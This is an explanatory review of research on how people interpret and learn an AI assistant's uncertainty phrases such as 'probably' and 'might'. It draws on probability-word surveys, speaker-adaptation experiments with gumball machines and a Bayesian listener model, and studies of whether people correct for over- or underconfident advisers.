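# How users learn what an AI assistant means by "probably": adapting to its uncertainty phrases over repeated use

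## What is an AI assistant's hedging pattern, and what would learning it involve?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often signal how sure they are of an answer with uncertainty phrases such as "might", "probably" or "I'm fairly confident". These phrases matter because assistants make mistakes, hardly anyone checks every answer, and there is often no other visible sign of which answers are likely to be wrong. But the phrases have no fixed numerical meaning. The answers one assistant marks "probably" may be right nearly every time, while another's are wrong one time in three. An assistant's *hedging pattern* is which uncertainty phrases it regularly uses, how often it uses them, and how often it is right when it uses each.

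People who work with the same assistant for months could in principle learn its hedging pattern, much as they might learn that a certain colleague's "should be fine" is a warning. Most of the research bears only indirectly on whether they do, because many of the experiments study human speakers and advisers, and many of those with AI present its confidence as a number rather than a phrase.

Suppose assistant A is right 90% of the time when it uses "probably", and assistant B is right 65% of the time. A user new to both reads the word as about 75%. That reading is ordinary, though slightly high. In the University of Illinois survey *Perception of Probability Words*, the middle half of respondents put "probably" between 60% and 75%. The user expects 25 mistakes in a hundred "probably" answers from either assistant, but A makes 10 and B makes 35.

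The effect of this misreading depends on what the user does with the answers. For an important task, the user might act on an answer unchecked only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. A's "probably" answers meet that threshold, but the user takes "probably" to mean 75%, so they check every one and mostly waste the effort. For a less important task, the threshold might be 70%. The user then accepts B's "probably" answers unchecked, although fewer than 70% of them are right. The user relies too little on A and too much on B, where *reliance* means acting on an assistant's answer, as distinct from saying that one trusts it. A user who does not keep track of the two assistants separately may never notice. If A and B supply equal numbers of "probably" answers, 77.5% of them are right overall, which seems to confirm the user's estimate of 75%.

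How often an assistant hedges is also part of its pattern, because the absence of a hedge can be informative. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots snippets of news articles to identify. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time and hedged in 7.5% of its responses. On that task, a regular user would have had more to learn about its unhedged statements than about any particular hedging phrase.

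### How differently people read the same words

The *generic reading* of a phrase is the meaning a listener gives it before knowing anything about the speaker. The 75% in the example is one person's generic reading, and other people's differ. The classic measurements come from psychology and involve no AI. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) showed people pairs of spinners (wheels of chance with a coloured sector) and asked which spinner a given word described better, and by how much. From the answers, they worked out how well each word fitted every probability from 0 to 1 for each person. The differences between people were large but stable.

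Participants in the same study also gave the lowest and highest probability that each phrase could stand for. According to *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995), the median range was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". These ranges are for individual people and don't include disagreement between them. People's vocabularies also differ. In another experiment in the review, 20 participants came up with 111 distinct phrases for 11 spinner settings. In about half the cases, a phrase varied more across one person's own uses than between people, so an assistant would not have to be very consistent to match human speakers.

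*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990), which pooled 20 studies covering 52 expressions, seems to give a different picture. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers, and for most expressions the averages varied only modestly from study to study. "Possible" was an exception, with distinctly different meanings for different people. The two findings are compatible because groups can agree on average while their members disagree. A pooled average can help a company choose sensible wording for millions of users, but it helps much less in predicting what one of them will take "likely" to mean.

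In a more recent online quiz, reported in Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, over 5,000 participants again gave very different numbers for the same words. They disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which has an official British definition of 40–50%. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had GPT-5 mini write answers with hedges of varying strength and asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence each answer conveyed. English readers gave ranges about 23 points wide on average. Even after the researchers removed careless respondents, some readers' ranges for the same expression did not overlap.

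Context also changes how people interpret a phrase. Wallsten and Budescu describe weather forecasters who took "chance" to mean 39% when it referred to a sprained ankle and 18% when it referred to a life-threatening reaction to a flu shot, though their own profession's rules tie the word to 30–50% in rain forecasts. Listeners also tend to interpret a phrase as closer to 50% than the speaker meant. A study of learning therefore has to take its "before" measurement from the same person and the same kind of question, rather than from a table of average meanings.

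### From phrase to belief, and from belief to being right

The figures of 90% and 65% each depend on two things. The first is how sure the speaker is when using "probably". Human speakers differ in their threshold, the lowest probability at which they are willing to use a given phrase. The second is how often the speaker is right when they have a given degree of belief, such as being 80% sure.

Researchers commonly use consistency as a measurable proxy for an AI model's "degree of belief". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, sample more answers to the same question and count how many contradict the original sentence. Fewer contradictions mean higher internal confidence. They average this confidence over all sentences that contain a phrase to get the confidence associated with that phrase. They point out that a model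 might, unlike people, consistently use "perhaps" when its confidence is high. Such a model would mislead new users, but a patient user could learn its habit. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls wording "faithful" if it tracks the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is true.

*Calibration* is the match between a speaker's stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. Ulmer and colleagues give the standard formal definition, in which a proportion *p* of all answers stated with confidence *p* should be correct, so that 45 of 100 answers given with 45% confidence are right. "Probably" doesn't specify a number, so how well calibrated it is depends on how someone interprets it. Assistant A is underconfident for a user who takes its "probably" to mean 75%, but perfectly calibrated for one who takes it to mean 90%.

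If the phrase carries no information beyond the belief behind it, the two links combine in a simple sum over all levels of belief *b*:

P(right | "probably") = Σ P(belief is *b* | "probably") × P(right | belief is *b*)

B's 65% can therefore arise in more than one way. B may use "probably" when its internal confidence is about 65%, and be right about that often. The only problem then is that B uses the word for a slightly lower probability than the user does. Or B may use the word when its confidence is 80% but be right only 65% of the time, which makes it overconfident. The user doesn't need to know which is true to interpret "probably", but the difference matters when B uses another phrase or states a number. If B is overconfident, the user probably needs to discount its "almost certainly" and its "80%" too. If B only uses "probably" differently, the user can take the "80%" at face value.

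A user can also learn directly how often a phrase goes with a correct answer. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) defines the confidence of a phrase as the model's accuracy on the questions where its answer contains that phrase. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, similarly use right and wrong answers to fit a number to each phrase, and these numbers differ from the ones people assign. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, found that 19 models disagreed most about "possible", a word people also disagree about. These studies describe models and do not yet show whether users, who don't keep a record of right and wrong answers, do anything comparable.

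Speakers sometimes hedge to be polite, which makes their phrases a less reliable guide to what they believe. *Strategic Use of (Un)certainty Expressions* (2021), a study of human speakers, gives the example of a valuer who is certain that a painting is worthless but tells the owner "I believe" it isn't worth much. A listener who takes every hedge as a sign of doubt will misread such a speaker, and simply counting right and wrong answers would mix polite hedges with those that express doubt.

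When someone says "might" about an event that looks 60% likely, a listener may conclude either that this speaker uses "might" for fairly likely events or that the speaker has misjudged the odds. *Semantic-Pragmatic Adaptation to Variable Use of Temporal Expressions* (Cao and Schuster, 2025) describes an experiment that removed the second possibility. Participants saw a fictional traveller in an airport queue, next to a sign showing the expected wait in minutes, so he had nothing to misjudge. When the sign showed 30 minutes, one group always heard him say "for a bit" and the other "for a while". Afterwards, each group expected him to use the phrase it had heard for a wider range of waits. The most likely explanation is that participants had learned how he used the words, though Cao and Schuster concede that they may instead have learned how long waits in that setting tend to be. The experiment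 also tested words for time, used by a human character, so it is only indirect evidence about how users learn what an assistant means by "probably".

Users of an assistant also have poorer evidence than participants in these experiments. In Schuster and Degen (2019), *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions*, participants could see the contents of a gumball machine while a speaker described it, so they knew the true probability behind every "might". Someone who asks an assistant about a tax rule sees at most whether the answer turned out right, and often not even that. The usual 95% margin of error around A's success rate shrinks to 15 points, the gap between 90% and 75%, after about 15 checked "probably" answers. For B, the gap is 10 points and the outcomes are more mixed, so it takes nearly 90. A user may begin to adapt well before that, but on thin evidence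 and sometimes in the wrong direction.

### What would count as having learned it

A listener who has learned a speaker's pattern holds a *speaker-specific model*, a set of beliefs about how that speaker uses uncertainty phrases, kept separate from beliefs about other speakers. The listener can use this model for *recalibration*, which means mentally correcting the speaker's stated confidence. For example, a user recalibrates when they hear B's "probably", think "75%", and lower it to 65%.

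Listeners can also adjust to who is speaking without a model of the individual. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which people heard odd sentences such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter". They more often assumed that a "to" was missing when the speaker had a strong foreign accent. They were applying an expectation about a category of speakers, much as someone does who discounts every "probably" because it comes from an AI. For human speakers, *Probabilistic adaptation of language comprehension for individual speakers* (2025) suggests that listeners may start from such a template, based on traits like age and region of origin, and refine it into a model of the individual through repeated interaction.

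Evidence of learning should therefore pass three tests. First, the user's interpretation has to change with exposure to the assistant, whether the comparison is before and after or between people with more and less experience of it. Second, the change has to go in the direction of the assistant's real usage, so that the user's reading of "probably" rises from 75% for A and falls for B. Third, the change must not carry over fully to other speakers. A user who lowers their reading of everybody's "probably" after a month with B has learned something other than B's hedging pattern.

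The word "wholesale" is deliberate, because some carry-over is normal. Schuster and Degen had participants listen to two people, a cautious one who used "might" for a 60% chance and a confident one who used "probably" for it. Participants came to expect different words from each, whichever speaker they had heard last. But the effect was 0.49 standard deviations, much smaller than the 1.26 in an earlier experiment with only one speaker. When both speakers used the words identically, participants formed considerably stronger expectations than with the mixed pair. Schuster and Degen conclude that listeners track both the individual speaker and the overall situation. Requiring no carry-over between two assistants would set a higher standard than people meet with two human speakers.

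A general rise or fall in trust can look like learning an assistant's hedging pattern. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which confident human speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility once they prove wrong. Listeners can lose trust in this way without learning anything about particular words. Telling the two apart requires testing several phrases. Suppose a third invented assistant, C, is right 80% of the time when it says "certainly", 75% when it says "probably" and 60% when it says "might", and a user's generic readings of those words are 95%, 75% and 40%. A user who learns C's pattern will lower their reading of "certainly", keep "probably" the same and raise "might", whereas a user who only loses trust in C will lower all three. An experiment that tested only "certainly" would find a drop in both cases. The two are harder to distinguish when an assistant is overconfident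 with every phrase, because even a user who learns its pattern perfectly will lower every reading. The only evidence of learning is then the size of each correction, which should match the assistant's record for that phrase.

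## How do listeners learn one speaker's use of "might" and "probably"?

The most detailed evidence on how people learn someone's use of uncertainty phrases comes from experiments with human speakers. Schuster and Degen (2020) showed in *I know what you're probably going to say* that 20 short videos of a speaker are enough to change which of these phrases listeners expect from that person. They also built a mathematical model of what the listeners learn.

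### The gumball experiments

In each scene, a child asks for a gumball of a particular colour, such as blue. The machine is too high for the child to see into, so an adult who can see the contents answers "You'll get a blue one", "You might get a blue one" or "You'll probably get a blue one". The participant can also see the contents, and so can link the adult's choice of words to the chance of getting a blue gumball, which is 60% if 60% of the gumballs are blue. The gumballs tumble constantly so that nobody can count them.

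Schuster and Degen first measured what people expect of a speaker they have never heard. They showed 420 people machines with anything from 0% to 100% of the right colour, and gave each person two possible answers. Participants divided 100 points between these answers and "something else", according to how likely they thought the adult was to say each. When the answers contained "might" and "probably", the two got similar numbers of points on average when about 60% of the machine's contents were the right colour. But one participant expected "probably" only above 75%, while another expected it as soon as the chance passed 50%.

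The ratings also depended on which other answer was available. At 75%, people readily expected the speaker to say "might" if the alternative was a plain "You'll get a blue one", but not if it was "probably". So the meaning a phrase conveys depends partly on what else the speaker could have said.

In Experiment 2a, 80 new recruits each watched 20 videos of one speaker. Half watched a cautious speaker, who said "might" whenever the chance was 60%, and the others watched a confident speaker, who said "probably" at 60%. In the rest of the videos, both speakers used words in ways that people in the first experiment had found natural. Experiment 2b repeated this with another 80 recruits and five extra videos.

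| Experiment | Speaker | "Might" | "Probably" | No hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Cautious | 10 videos at 60% | 5 at 90% | 5 at 100% |
| 2a | Confident | 5 at 25% | 10 at 60% | 5 at 100% |
| 2b | Cautious | 10 at 60% | 10 at 90% | 5 at 100% |
| 2b | Confident | 10 at 25% | 10 at 60% | 5 at 100% |

After the videos, participants again divided 100 points, this time according to what they expected the speaker to say. At 60%, those who had watched the cautious speaker in Experiment 2a gave more points to "might", and those who had watched the confident speaker gave more to "probably". To compare responses across all the probabilities, Schuster and Degen plotted each participant's points for a phrase as a curve and measured the area under it, which is larger when someone expects the phrase at more of the probabilities. The area for "might" minus the area for "probably" was larger among those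 who had watched the cautious speaker, with t(59) = 4.98. The *t* value compares a difference with the variation between people, and researchers usually treat anything above about 2 as more than chance. This analysis excludes 19 people who failed attention checks, but the result held when they were included.

Experiment 2a has a simpler possible explanation, however. Participants may have learned only that one speaker likes "might" and the other likes "probably", without noticing which probabilities went with which word, because the cautious speaker said "might" twice as often as "probably" and the confident speaker did the reverse. With the extra videos in Experiment 2b, both speakers said each word ten times, so someone who only counted words would have expected the same from both. The two audiences still differed (t(63) = 2.99), so participants must have connected the words with the probabilities.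 The result also counts against simple priming, in which a word comes to mind more easily because the listener has just heard it often.

So far, participants had only said which words they expected. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs to infer the probability from the word. Experiment 3 tested this with 80 more recruits, who watched the videos from Experiment 2b and then heard the same speaker without seeing the machine. They distributed ten coins over nine possible machines to show which one they thought the speaker was looking at. Those who had watched the cautious speaker inferred higher probabilities from both "might" (t(76) = 5.84) and "probably" (t(76) = 3.92). This adjustment is correct, because a speaker who says only "might" at 60% must need a higher probability before saying "probably". An earlier version of the experiment used sliders instead of coins and gave weaker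 results in the same direction, but the sliders confused many participants.

### What a listener has to know about a speaker

What "probably" conveys depends on the speaker's thresholds and *phrase preferences*, which are tendencies to choose one phrase over another when both would be true. Schuster and Degen illustrate the difference with three imaginary speakers, here called Ann, Ben and Cara, who describe the chance of snow using "might", "probably" or "almost certainly".

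Ann is willing to say "probably" above 60% and "almost certainly" above 90%. A listener who knows this can take her "probably" to mean 60–90%, since she would have used the stronger phrase for anything higher. Ben's thresholds are 75% and 95%, so his "probably" means 75–95%. Cara has the same thresholds as Ben but strongly dislikes saying "almost certainly", so a listener can infer very little from her not saying it, and her "probably" can mean anything from 75% to 100%.

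An AI assistant that avoided strong claims would resemble Cara. It would say "probably" even about some answers that were practically certain, and users who assumed it would tell them when it was sure would underestimate how likely those answers were to be correct.

### How the model works

The model is one of the Rational Speech Act models, in which speakers choose their words with a listener in mind and listeners infer the speaker's meaning from that choice. It starts with an imaginary listener who takes every phrase literally. On hearing a phrase with threshold *θ*, this listener rules out every probability below *θ* and considers all the others equally likely. The higher the threshold, the fewer possibilities remain and the more informative the phrase is, with informativeness equal to 1/(1 − *θ*). Ann is willing to say "might" above 10% and "probably" above 60%, so the informativeness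 of her "might" is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and that of her "probably" is 1/0.4, or 2.5.

The speaker weighs the informativeness of each true phrase against its *cost*, a number that expresses phrase preference and is higher for phrases the speaker would rather avoid. The choice rule is:

P(speaker says the phrase) ∝ exp(*λ* × (log informativeness − cost))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and *λ* sets how reliably the speaker picks the best option. Schuster and Degen estimated *λ* at 2.21, but this example uses 2 to simplify the arithmetic. Suppose that the chance of snow is 70% and that all of Ann's phrases take the same effort to say. "Almost certainly" would be false. "Probably" is 2.25 times as informative as "might", and 2.25 squared is about 5, so she says "probably" about five times as often as "might".

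Under the same rule, a preference between phrases can greatly change what a speaker says. Ben is willing to say "might" above 30%. At a 97% chance of snow, he says "almost certainly" nearly every time and "probably" only 4% of the time. If Cara's dislike of "almost certainly" lowers its score by 3 points (an invented figure) relative to her other phrases, she says "probably" 84% of the time at 97%.

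Listeners don't know a new speaker's thresholds or how readily the speaker uses each phrase, so the model gives them a range of beliefs about both. They predict what the speaker will say by averaging over all the speakers they consider possible. Schuster and Degen estimated these starting beliefs from the ratings of the 420 people in their first experiment. Most of the estimated thresholds for "might" were just above zero, and most of those for "probably" were above 50%. The model used 18 adjustable numbers to fit 567 average ratings, and it explained at least 88% of the variation for every pair of answers. When Schuster and Degen left a pair out of the fitting and predicted it from the others, the model still explained at least 84%.

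The listener then learns by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

P(thresholds and costs | what the listener has heard) ∝ P(thresholds and costs) × P(what the listener has heard | thresholds and costs)

After each sentence, the listener gives more weight to the beliefs that made it likely and less to the others. To interpret a new phrase, the listener applies Bayes' rule again to infer which probabilities would have led this speaker to choose it.

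A simplified example with invented numbers shows how fast such learning can be. Suppose a listener knows that a speaker is either cautious or confident and considers the two equally likely. A cautious speaker is twice as likely as a confident one to say "might" when the chance is 60%. Each time the listener sees a 60% machine and hears "might", the odds that the speaker is cautious double. After five such sentences, the odds have risen from 1:1 to 32:1, which is a probability of 97%.

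Suppose also that "probably" means 85% on average from a cautious speaker and 70% from a confident one. Before hearing the speaker, the listener reads the word as 77.5%, halfway between the two. This reading rises to 80% after one sentence, 82% after two and 84.5% after five. These figures ignore the small amount that the new "probably" reveals about the speaker. Over half of the change comes from the first two sentences.

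If cautious and confident speakers are equally likely to say "might" when an event has a 25% chance, hearing "might" at 25% doesn't change the listener's odds that the speaker is cautious, however often it happens. The full model works the same way but replaces the two types of speaker with a continuous range of possible thresholds, so the listener can also learn that a speaker is only slightly cautious.

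### Thresholds, preferences or both?

To find out what participants had learned, Schuster and Degen ran four versions of the model on the same sentences participants had heard. One version kept its beliefs fixed, and the others updated beliefs about costs, thresholds or both. The table shows how much of the variation in participants' average responses each version explained, where 1 would be a perfect match.

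| What the model updates | Experiment 2a | Experiment 2b | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.746 | 0.662 | 0.662 |
| Costs only | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.885 |
| Thresholds only | 0.874 | 0.877 | 0.888 |
| Thresholds and costs | 0.815 | 0.875 | 0.927 |

The evidence for thresholds is strong, because in both experiments on expectations, the model versions that updated thresholds did better than those that didn't. The evidence on phrase preferences is more mixed. Adding them to the model made the match worse in Experiment 2a, made no real difference in Experiment 2b and improved the match in Experiment 3.

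Schuster and Degen also calculated how probable each version made the participants' responses. The version that updated both thresholds and preferences did best in all three experiments, by odds of at least 10^116 to 1. They trust this measure more because it accounts for how uncertain each version's predictions are, and they conclude that listeners learn both. But the size of the odds means little, because for the experiments on expectations they turned every rating into ten simulated responses, which gave thousands of data points from a few dozen people. Treating these as independent evidence makes any difference between the versions look far more certain than it is.

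The result from Experiment 3 is more persuasive because Schuster and Degen used what the model had learned from the videos to predict how people would interpret the speaker, without fitting it to the responses from that experiment. The predictions were mostly accurate, although participants agreed more closely on the cautious speaker's "might" than the model predicted.

The model's account of Experiment 2b shows why thresholds and preferences are hard to separate. Both speakers used the two words equally often, yet in the model's estimates the cautious one preferred "might". Someone who says "might" at 60% may have a high threshold for "probably", or may consider "probably" true but prefer "might". A listener can tell these apart only by hearing the speaker describe many different probabilities, and each speaker in the videos described only three.

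Participants generalised beyond those three. People who heard the cautious speaker also expected "might" at low probabilities, although they had never heard that speaker describe any. The model predicted the same. This suggests that people combined what they had heard with their general knowledge of English rather than just memorising pairs of words and numbers.

### Keeping two speakers apart

Each participant in the 2020 experiments heard only one speaker, so participants may have been adapting to the gumball game rather than to the person. Schuster and Degen's 2019 experiment with two speakers is evidence against this (t(142) = 2.92), although its effect was much weaker than with one speaker. Part of the reduction came from having participants rate one speaker and then the other, since the first set of ratings seems to have influenced the second. In the first set alone, the effect was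 0.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 across both sets and 1.26 with a single speaker.

For the rest of the gap, Schuster and Degen preferred the explanation that participants blended each speaker's pattern with the overall average, rather than simply forgetting who said what. Their evidence came from a scripting error that made both speakers behave identically for another 104 recruits, for whom the effect rose to 1.68. If people were only confusing the speakers, two identical speakers should have produced about the same effect as one, because attributing a sentence to the wrong speaker would make no difference. Blending would instead make two identical speakers reinforce each other. The comparison is imperfect because these participants also saw more videos of each speaker.

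Schuster, Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions*, found that memory does affect adaptation after all. They reanalyzed the 2019 data for each participant, using the 2020 model to check whether the person's ratings of a speaker looked more like those of someone who had learned the cautious pattern or the confident one. Most people had similar expectations of both speakers. A smaller group had clearly learned both patterns, and the difference in the overall average came largely from them.

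Schuster and colleagues then repeated the two-speaker experiment and added tests of mental ability. One was the keep track task, which measures how well people update what they are holding in memory. They see a series of words from several categories and must remember the latest word in each category they are following. People with higher scores distinguished more sharply between the two speakers, both in an exploratory experiment (95 people in the relevant analysis) and in a preregistered one (91 people, p = 0.004). The exploratory experiment also tested how well people read emotions from photographs of eyes, how well they resist intuitive wrong answers, and how many authors they recognise. None of these predicted how well they distinguished the speakers, although only 67 people had usable scores on every test.

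In both experiments, participants' ratings of each speaker also leaned towards the speaker they had heard last. The 2019 analysis had found no reliable effect of order. A correlation cannot show that better memory causes better learning, and Schuster and colleagues propose testing this by giving people a second task that occupies their memory while they listen.

Participants in the study gave their expectations before hearing either speaker, which might have alerted them to the experiment's purpose. Schuster and colleagues also ran the experiment without this step, and the average ratings afterwards were almost identical (a correlation of 0.996). Researchers can therefore measure listeners' expectations beforehand without much risk of distorting the result.

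The two-speaker evidence has two gaps. When the speakers differed, the cautious one said "might" ten times and "probably" five times, and the confident one did the opposite. Experiment 2b removed this imbalance for single speakers. Participants who told the two speakers apart may therefore have learned which word each one favoured rather than which probabilities went with it. These experiments also measured only which words participants expected. They did not test whether participants interpreted "probably" differently depending on the speaker, as a user of two assistants would need to do.

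People also differ in how they adapt to other speaker traits. In *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, Mayn (2026) had participants build block structures from two speakers' written instructions. One speaker left out only what the reader could work out from context, while the other sometimes left out essential information. Over time, participants became more confident in their interpretations of the first speaker and less confident with the second, though some did not adapt at all. Mayn uses modelling to attribute the differences among those who did adapt to their initial expectations and how far they generalised from one speaker to the other.

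### What the listener can see

The gumball task makes learning possible by showing the listener the true probability, but a listener could still think that the speaker had misjudged the gumballs. Cao and Schuster removed that doubt with the sign in their airport experiment. Each of the 60 participants heard only 13 recordings, and both groups heard "for a bit" and "for a while" equally often, yet the groups formed different expectations (t(55) = 3.48). This extends the finding to another class of vague expressions. Although the traveller's voice was synthesised, participants saw a picture of a man, so the experiment does not show how people adapt to an AI.

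Unlike a listener who can see the sign and the gumballs, a chatbot user can't see the probability being described. When an assistant says that a medicine "might" interact with another, the user can't tell whether the assistant is cautious or the interaction really is unlikely. The phrase alone is therefore much weaker evidence than the phrase with the probability. In the invented example, each "might" at a visible 60% doubled the odds that the speaker was cautious, so five of them brought the odds to 32:1. If hearing "might" without seeing the probability multiplied the odds by only 1.1, reaching 32:1 would take 37 sentences. A user who asks mostly hard questions will also hear "might" often, and may conclude that the assistant is cautious when it is only responding to the difficulty.

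Users sometimes find out later whether an answer was right, and people can learn from such outcomes too, but they learn much less from a single outcome than from the probability itself. Users can also ask how sure the assistant is. Pezzelle and Fernández (2023), in *Semantic Adaptation to the Interpretation of Gradable Adjectives via Active Linguistic Interaction*, tested how much asking helps, using the words "big" and "small". Forty participants tried to work out which shapes a simulated speaker with a fixed threshold would call big, and learned after each attempt whether they had matched the speaker's usage. Those who could ask clarifying questions did better throughout, and their questions improved with practice, but their advantage over those who could not ask did not grow. Pezzelle and Fernández suggest that questions may mainly help people understand each other in the moment, without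 changing their lasting beliefs about what the speaker means. If the same is true of uncertainty phrases, asking an assistant "how sure are you?" would help with that answer but might teach the user little about what it means by "probably" the next time.

The speakers in the videos were also unusually easy to learn from because they always used the same word for the same probability and talked only about gumballs, and listeners were tested straight after the videos. The model predicts that the effect grows with the number of sentences a listener hears, but Schuster and Degen had not tested that systematically. The model also assumes that speakers want only to be informative and to use the phrases they like. A speaker who wants to encourage the child has another reason to say "probably", and a listener who suspects this should learn less about the speaker's threshold. Listeners may take such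 things into account, since Schuster (2020), in *Semantic-pragmatic adaptation*, found that the speaker's mood affects how they adapt.

Finally, people may not reason about an AI's choice of words as they do about a person's. Mayn had participants play a game in which they interpreted ambiguous messages made of picture symbols, and told them who had sent the messages. When asked directly, participants rated ChatGPT as highly competent at this kind of communication, but in the game they took its messages literally more often than a human adult's. The study tested responses to an AI speaker directly, but it did not test uncertainty phrases. If people treat those phrases the same way, they will be less likely to infer that the AI would have said "almost certainly" if it were sure. If an assistant had Ann's thresholds, they would take its "probably" to mean anything from 60% to 100%, even though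 it never meant more than 90%.

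## Do people correct for a human adviser's habitual over- or underconfidence?

Research on advice-taking resembles using an AI assistant more closely than the gumball experiments do, because participants hear how sure an adviser is and find out only later, if at all, whether the adviser was right. The evidence is still indirect, because the advisers are real or fictional people, and many of them express confidence with a number or a slider.

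A listener who sees only outcomes can easily miss an adviser's overconfidence. Suppose an adviser always claims to be 90% sure but is right only 70% of the time. Over ten answers, this adviser has a 38% chance of making two or fewer mistakes, which would not look odd for someone who really is right 90% of the time.

A person who notices that an adviser is overconfident can trust the adviser less overall, switch to another adviser, or keep using the advice but read "90%" as 70%.

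### Penalties for being confidently wrong

People generally assume that a confident adviser is more likely to be right, a tendency psychologists call the confidence heuristic. According to *Trust is a two way street*, this tendency persists even when advisers exaggerate their confidence to gain influence.

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) showed that a visible mistake can make a confident witness less credible than an uncertain one. Jarrett (2007) describes the two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students read a courtroom transcript. They found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted being uncertain. When the witness had got a time wrong, they found the confident version less credible. In the other, 103 people compared two witnesses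 who contradicted each other about a car accident. They believed the confident one until they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, and then found the uncertain one more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude from similar experiments that people treat confidence as a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well the two match. But judging a witness after one error is very different from learning an adviser's habits, and an adviser who loses credibility may still have influence.

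Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. An adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body then suggested a ten-pound range and stated a confidence level, which averaged 95% for some advisers and 30% for others. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. For the next five, the adviser stated no confidence level and participants got no feedback.

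Sah and colleagues found that participants rated advisers who had been wrong as less credible if they had been confident (2.23 on average) than if they had been unconfident (2.84). But the advisers' earlier confidence made no reliable difference to how far participants moved their estimates towards the advice. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average was 0.84 for advisers who had been right and 0.54 for those who had been wrong.

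The experiment shows that people may think less of someone for being confidently wrong without giving that person's advice any less weight. It does not prove that people can't recalibrate. Each adviser was always right or always wrong, so participants gained nothing by working out what a given level of confidence meant.

In a second study, with 377 people, Sah and colleagues varied how easily participants could check the adviser. With free feedback, the adviser's accuracy again determined how far people followed the advice. Without feedback, people moved their estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's. A third group could buy feedback on each photograph for one lottery ticket, and a perfect estimate earned two. This group also followed confident advisers more. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% ever bought feedback, compared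 with 53% of those with an unconfident one.

An adviser's confidence therefore made people less likely to check, even though checking could have revealed overconfidence. Checking an AI assistant's answers takes time rather than lottery tickets, but if users react in the same way, they will collect the least evidence about the answers that sound most certain.

### A direct test of recalibration

Stanciu and Fiser designed an experiment to separate recalibration from a general preference for one adviser. They explain the idea with an example of two classmates, Anna and Emma, who both scored 70% on the last maths test. Anna had expected 100% and Emma 60%. Now Anna says she is 90% sure she can solve an equation, and Emma says 70%. Subtracting Anna's 30 points of overconfidence leaves 60%, and adding Emma's 10 points of underconfidence gives 80%. Emma is therefore the better person to ask, although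 she sounds less sure.

Stanciu and Fiser (2021), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers?*, proposed that people would correct for an adviser's habitual over- or underconfidence after experience with that adviser. They reported the results in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers or take their confidence at face value?* (2022). Over 120 rounds, sixty people watched two fictional advisers guess which of two pictures showed a particular kind of alien. The advisers answered on a slider that ran from "Definitely left" through "I don't know" to "Definitely right", and participants then saw the correct answer. Every 30 rounds, participants also saw how many answers each adviser had got right and its average confidence.

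Participants then placed 60 bets of their own without seeing the pictures. The advisers disagreed every time, so participants could only choose whom to follow. They received no feedback during this stage, but could earn a bonus for betting well.

Each participant had one calibrated adviser and one who was underconfident, for half the participants, or overconfident, for the rest. The two advisers were right equally often. Everyone also did the task with a comparison pair, which was either two identical advisers or two who were equally confident but not equally accurate.

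The table shows how many points more confident the first adviser in each pair had to be before participants were equally likely to follow either one. A negative number means participants favoured the first adviser even when that adviser was slightly less confident. A participant who took confidence at face value would score 0 for every pair.

| Pair of advisers | Prediction if people recalibrate | Result |
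|---|---|---|
| Calibrated and underconfident | +15 | −3.8 |
| Calibrated and overconfident | −15 | −0.4 |
| More accurate and less accurate | −15 | −13.2 |
| Identical | 0 | −0.1 |

Participants should have given the underconfident adviser's answers extra weight, but they slightly favoured the calibrated adviser, who sounded surer. On average, they did not correct for the other adviser's overconfidence, although individuals varied widely.

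The same participants who failed to correct for the overconfident adviser adjusted well in the comparison pair, where the advisers differed in accuracy. Those two advisers sounded equally sure, so participants had to treat the same stated confidence differently depending on who gave it, and they did so by nearly the right amount. They could manage this just by noticing who was right more often and favouring that adviser. To correct for overconfidence when both advisers were right equally often, they had to compare each one's record with how sure that adviser had sounded.

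Participants also did not consistently come to prefer the better-calibrated adviser. When asked whom they would rather work with, 77% chose the calibrated adviser over the underconfident one, but 60% chose the overconfident adviser over the calibrated one, which is not reliably different from an even split. Sah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Price and Stone (2004) in which people did prefer the overconfident adviser. Two advisers made the same 24 predictions about whether shares would rise or fall, and 18 were correct, but one adviser added 15 points of confidence to each prediction. Someone who judges the predictions one at a time will find the more confident adviser more impressive in those 18 cases, which may explain the preference.

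When participants rated their own confidence, they also ignored how sure the adviser they had not followed was. If one adviser is 90% sure of "left" and an equally good one is 85% sure of "right", the person choosing should be close to undecided. Participants instead reported about as much confidence as the adviser they had followed, though Stanciu and Fiser note that participants may have been rating the adviser rather than their own decision.

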